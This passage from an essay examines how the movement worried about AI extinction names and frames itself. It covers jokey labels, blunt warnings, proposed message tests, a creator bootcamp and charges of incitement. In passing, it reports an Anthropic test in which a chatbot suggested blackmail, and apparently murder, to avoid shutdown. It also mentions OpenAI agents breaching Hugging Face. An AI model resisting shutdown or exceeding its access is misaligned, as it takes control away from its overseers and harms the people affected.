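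The "-ism" may also cause trouble. One forum writer objected to "doomer" because it turns a conclusion from evidence, which people should revise as new evidence arrives, into a lasting fact about what sort of person they are. Arguments then become contests between tribes. The writer preferred descriptions such as "people who think AI is worth worrying about", and thought their length might help by slightly discouraging discussion of people instead of arguments. Some of the people described by "notkilleveryoneism" chose the name themselves, but it also encourages people to join a side.

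### Plain speech about death

Sherman's own history supports being blunt about extinction. He knew nothing about AI until he came across an essay in *Time* in which Yudkowsky predicted that everyone would die if somebody built a too-powerful AI under present conditions. The prediction did not put him off, and he went on to run organisations that try to spread it.

A participant in the discussion of *AI pause governance advocacy might be net negative* made a similar claim about officials. Michael Cohen, an AI researcher, had spoken at Britain's House of Commons about the possibility of AI killing everyone. The participant thought that when policymakers now ask for an explanation, playing down the risk of extinction only makes them “less worried and more dismissive”, and that many think tanks had not noticed this change. Another reader thought a campaigner could describe the worst case and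 still recommend more palatable policies. Neither offered evidence beyond personal experience. The plainly worded *Time* essay soon came up at a White House press briefing, though it apparently persuaded nobody there. A forum reader compared the clip of the briefing to *Don't Look Up*, a film in which the authorities fail to act on a warning about a comet.

The usual alternative is a milder term. Some years before “notkilleveryoneism” appeared, one forum writer proposed saying “AI accidents” instead of “AI risk”. The phrase implies no malice, and it puts superintelligence at the far end of a scale that starts with believable mishaps, such as a household robot that is told to cook something for dinner and cooks the cat. Junior officials might then be able to raise the subject without their superiors laughing at them.

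A critic of the phrase "AI accidents" answered that an accident is a departure from a system's normal behaviour, whereas the fear is of a machine whose normal behaviour is destructive. Another predicted that the phrase would get "fewer funny looks, but only by conflating and muddling the issues". The best argument for a blunt name is probably that people accept "AI accidents" partly because they can think of robots bumping into furniture, whereas nobody will think "notkilleveryoneism" is about that.

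Blunt warnings can also do harm. A reader commenting on *A dialogue with myself concerning Eliezer Yudkowsky* thanked the post's author for helping after Yudkowsky's writings had left the reader “paralyzed by the fear”. Someone else in the discussion agreed that humanity had to respond quickly but found Yudkowsky's approach “a bit ... much”. The first comment describes one person's distress, which came from long essays rather than a coined word. Joking may make the same fear easier for some people to live with, but that is also a guess.

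### What experiments could show

No known experiment compares “AI notkilleveryoneism” with another name or measures how the joke affects people's opinion of the danger. Long ago, in a discussion of the phrase “AI accidents”, someone suggested testing it against the alternative in the next survey of AI researchers. Someone else replied that researchers might approve of preventing “accidents” because they were thinking of self-driving cars, so higher approval for the milder phrase could mean only that they had understood the question differently. A comparison between “notkilleveryoneism” and “AI safety” would have the same flaw unless everyone first read the same description of the problem.

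The Inquirer reports that Drew Spartz, who makes videos about AI danger, published one about an Anthropic test in which a chatbot suggested it could resort to blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video flopped. Spartz then replaced “blackmail” in the title with “murder”, using a detail he had found deep in Anthropic's paper, and the video went on to get 10 million views. This suggests that death attracts clicks, but Spartz had no comparison group. YouTube may have started recommending the video for some other reason, and nobody can tell from a click whether the viewer came away worried or amused.

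Other causes could easily hide the effect of wording. Together, all the videos on ControlAI's own YouTube channel drew just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026. A single paid collaboration with an established creator drew 1.6 million, and an episode of Green's science show that ControlAI sponsored drew 1.8 million. Most of that difference must come from the creators' existing audiences, and it is far larger than any difference a better name could plausibly make.

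Surveys have measured concern about AI risks, but not whether the name given to a risk affects that concern. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who work on AI safety, found that the public ranks existential risk last among its worries about AI. According to Transformer, this was true of every demographic group. The result is compatible with the earlier survey in which most Americans called extinction risk a global priority, since people can want governments to deal with a danger and still worry more about their jobs.

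Studies of humour about other dangers would apply only partly here. A funny advertisement against smoking might work as well as a solemn one, but most of its audience would already believe that smoking kills, so the joke could not cast much doubt on that. A person who hears “notkilleveryoneism” for the first time has yet to decide whether the danger is real, and may take the joke as evidence that it isn't.

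A direct test would need at least four labels, because "notkilleveryoneism" is both blunt and funny. Researchers could randomly assign people to see a blunt joke, a blunt sober phrase, a mild joke or a mild sober phrase, give them all the same explanation, and ask how serious they think the problem is. Comparing the joking labels with the sober ones would give an estimate of the joke's effect, separate from the effect of mentioning death. If the joke lowered the share of people who call the danger serious from 55 to 50 per cent, researchers would need about 1,560 people per label to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the drop at the usual significance level.

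### A bestseller without the joke

Without such a test, Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is a useful comparison, because it is as blunt as the word but has no joke in it. Little, Brown published it on 16 September 2025, and by 5 October it was on the New York Times bestseller lists. The Guardian made it book of the day. Steven Levy of Wired thought its scenarios “too bizarre to be true” but could not be sure that the authors were wrong. So a flat statement that everybody will die can reach many readers and be treated with respect by at least some reviewers.

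Other reviewers criticized the book in much the same way that people might criticize “notkilleveryoneism”. In the New York Times, Stephen Marche compared it to a Scientology manual. Gareth Watkins wrote in the New Statesman that it was not a serious book, and that Yudkowsky's legacy was to make the world “cheaper, sillier, and more Online”. Watkins was judging Yudkowsky's whole career, so years of in-jokes may have contributed to his verdict, but Marche's comparison suggests that a sober title does not stop critics from calling the work cultish. Adam Becker, in the Atlantic, accepted that the authors were earnest but thought them “just wrong”.

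None of this shows whether the joke made the concern seem less serious. The book had 256 pages of argument and a large publisher to promote it, and a coined word has neither. Nobody published the same book under a humorous title to compare sales.

### A bootcamp that kept it

Some of the same people then tried the joke on a wide audience. In July 2026 nearly 60 online video creators moved into Lighthaven, a converted hotel in Berkeley that the rationality community uses as a clubhouse, for a month-long programme called Plz Don't Kill Us. MIRI paid part of the cost. According to Transformer's *Plz Don’t Kill Us*, participants lived there rent-free but had to post a video of at least 15 seconds every day or leave.

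The name is blunt and funny like "notkilleveryoneism", but a child could read it aloud and nobody needs it explained. But the programme's application form also included an obscene question about a cow. An organiser called keltan, who works for MIRI, said the question let people "filter themselves out" if the people there would shock them. Others who worried about extinction had begged the organisers to remove it.

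The organisers wanted people who were more engaging than the usual researchers to explain the danger. They also hoped to help new creators build audiences who trusted them, and to have well-known friends to call on in a future emergency, so they told participants they didn't have to mention AI at all.

Their only results so far are view counts for a few videos. The clearest success on an AI topic was a TikTok by Avisha NessAiver that corrected false claims about how much water data centres use. It got more than 6 million views, but it rebutted a criticism of the AI industry and was not about extinction. Avalon Warren, who has more than 1.3 million followers and had mostly posted about fashion and make-up, made a video about the breach of the company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which was close to what the organisers had hoped for. Most participants never went viral, and the most viewed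 video was a sketch about a woman who texts her former boyfriend.

keltan hoped that the programme would get more views per dollar than advertising, but the organisers had not carried out a full review when Transformer reported on it, and the article gives no such figure. Even that figure would count viewers, without showing whether anybody had changed their mind.

The sharpest criticism came from inside the programme. CJ the X, a mentor who has also advised MIRI on communication, thought outsiders might see another expensive Californian operation trying to manipulate them. CJ also suspected that without a moral argument, such as one about billionaires or family values, the programme could reach only people who already agreed with its founders. Becca, an opera singer who took part, went to a protest against the AI race that July and felt the same “ick” that her friends feel whenever AI comes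 up. “This makes us very dunkable,” she said, meaning easy to mock. The investor Marc Andreessen called the scene a “Berkeley lifestyle grift” funded by “dark money”. These critics disliked the money, the setting or the politics, and none singled out the joke in the name.

### The charge of incitement

People who say that “doomer” rhetoric incites violence assume that others take it very seriously. OpenAI's Chris Lehane and others made this charge after the Molotov cocktail attack on Sam Altman's house on 10 April 2026. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters and reportedly found a manifesto in his backpack with the names and home addresses of other AI executives. He had written online about existential risk, and the Inquirer reports that an account in his name had posted about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

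The reasoning behind the charge is that a person who believes a company is about to kill everyone may conclude that burning down its offices is the lesser evil. Some campaigners have said things that encourage that conclusion. The Center for AI Safety parted with Sherman a little over two weeks after hiring him, when clips surfaced in which he said that the “proper reaction” to the AI race was to burn the laboratories down. Sherman said he regretted the language and had meant that the public would reasonably want the work shut down.

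The suspect had reportedly posted 34 times on the public message board of PauseAI, an activist group. PauseAI said it “unequivocally condemns” the attack and all forms of violence. Transformer's writer argues more broadly that climate activists have spent decades warning the public that civilisation is at stake, without producing the violence one would expect if such warnings reliably radicalised people. On this view, political organising makes attacks less likely because it gives angry people something else to do.

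The climate comparison is reassuring but imperfect. Few climate campaigners say that a handful of identifiable companies will soon kill everyone, and that claim gives a violent person a much clearer target. But one suspect is too few to show that the rhetoric raises the risk of violence, and many who cheered the attack online seemed angry at billionaires rather than afraid of extinction. The published accounts don't connect the suspect with the word "notkilleveryoneism". If the rhetoric does contribute to violence, the danger comes from the claim that everyone will die, which a sober name would state just as clearly.

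### A moral fight with developers

Forum writers have also disagreed about how harshly to speak about the people who build AI. One wanted campaigners to denounce them as “traitors to our species”, including those who do safety work inside the companies. Another replied that “AI Notkilleveryoneism” could not sustain this, because both sides lose moral standing when a movement calls its opponents evil. The second writer drew a comparison with vegetarians, who could win such a fight if they were already 90 per cent of the population, because the meat-eaters would run out of moral standing first. If they were only 1 per cent, they would lose credibility that they needed for recruiting. The writer thought the movement's main obstacle was that the danger “sounds like science fiction”, and that a quarrel would not help with that. If campaigners had to attack somebody, the writer added, they should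 attack only the heads of the companies, who had less moral standing than their staff.

The first writer thought the movement was already much closer to 90 per cent than to 1 per cent. But polls showing that people worry about AI don't show that they regard AI developers as wicked, and the fight would be about whether the developers are wicked.

People in the movement also seem to object little to hostile language. In the discussion of *Promoting enmity and bad vibes around AI safety*, one participant cited a public message in which Yudkowsky told Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of War, that the heads of AI companies would "discard you like used toilet paper" if they could. The participant doubted this claim and was struck by how few people had criticised Yudkowsky for writing it. A cabinet secretary who reads that message will form a view of how serious the movement is, even if they have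 never heard its joke name.
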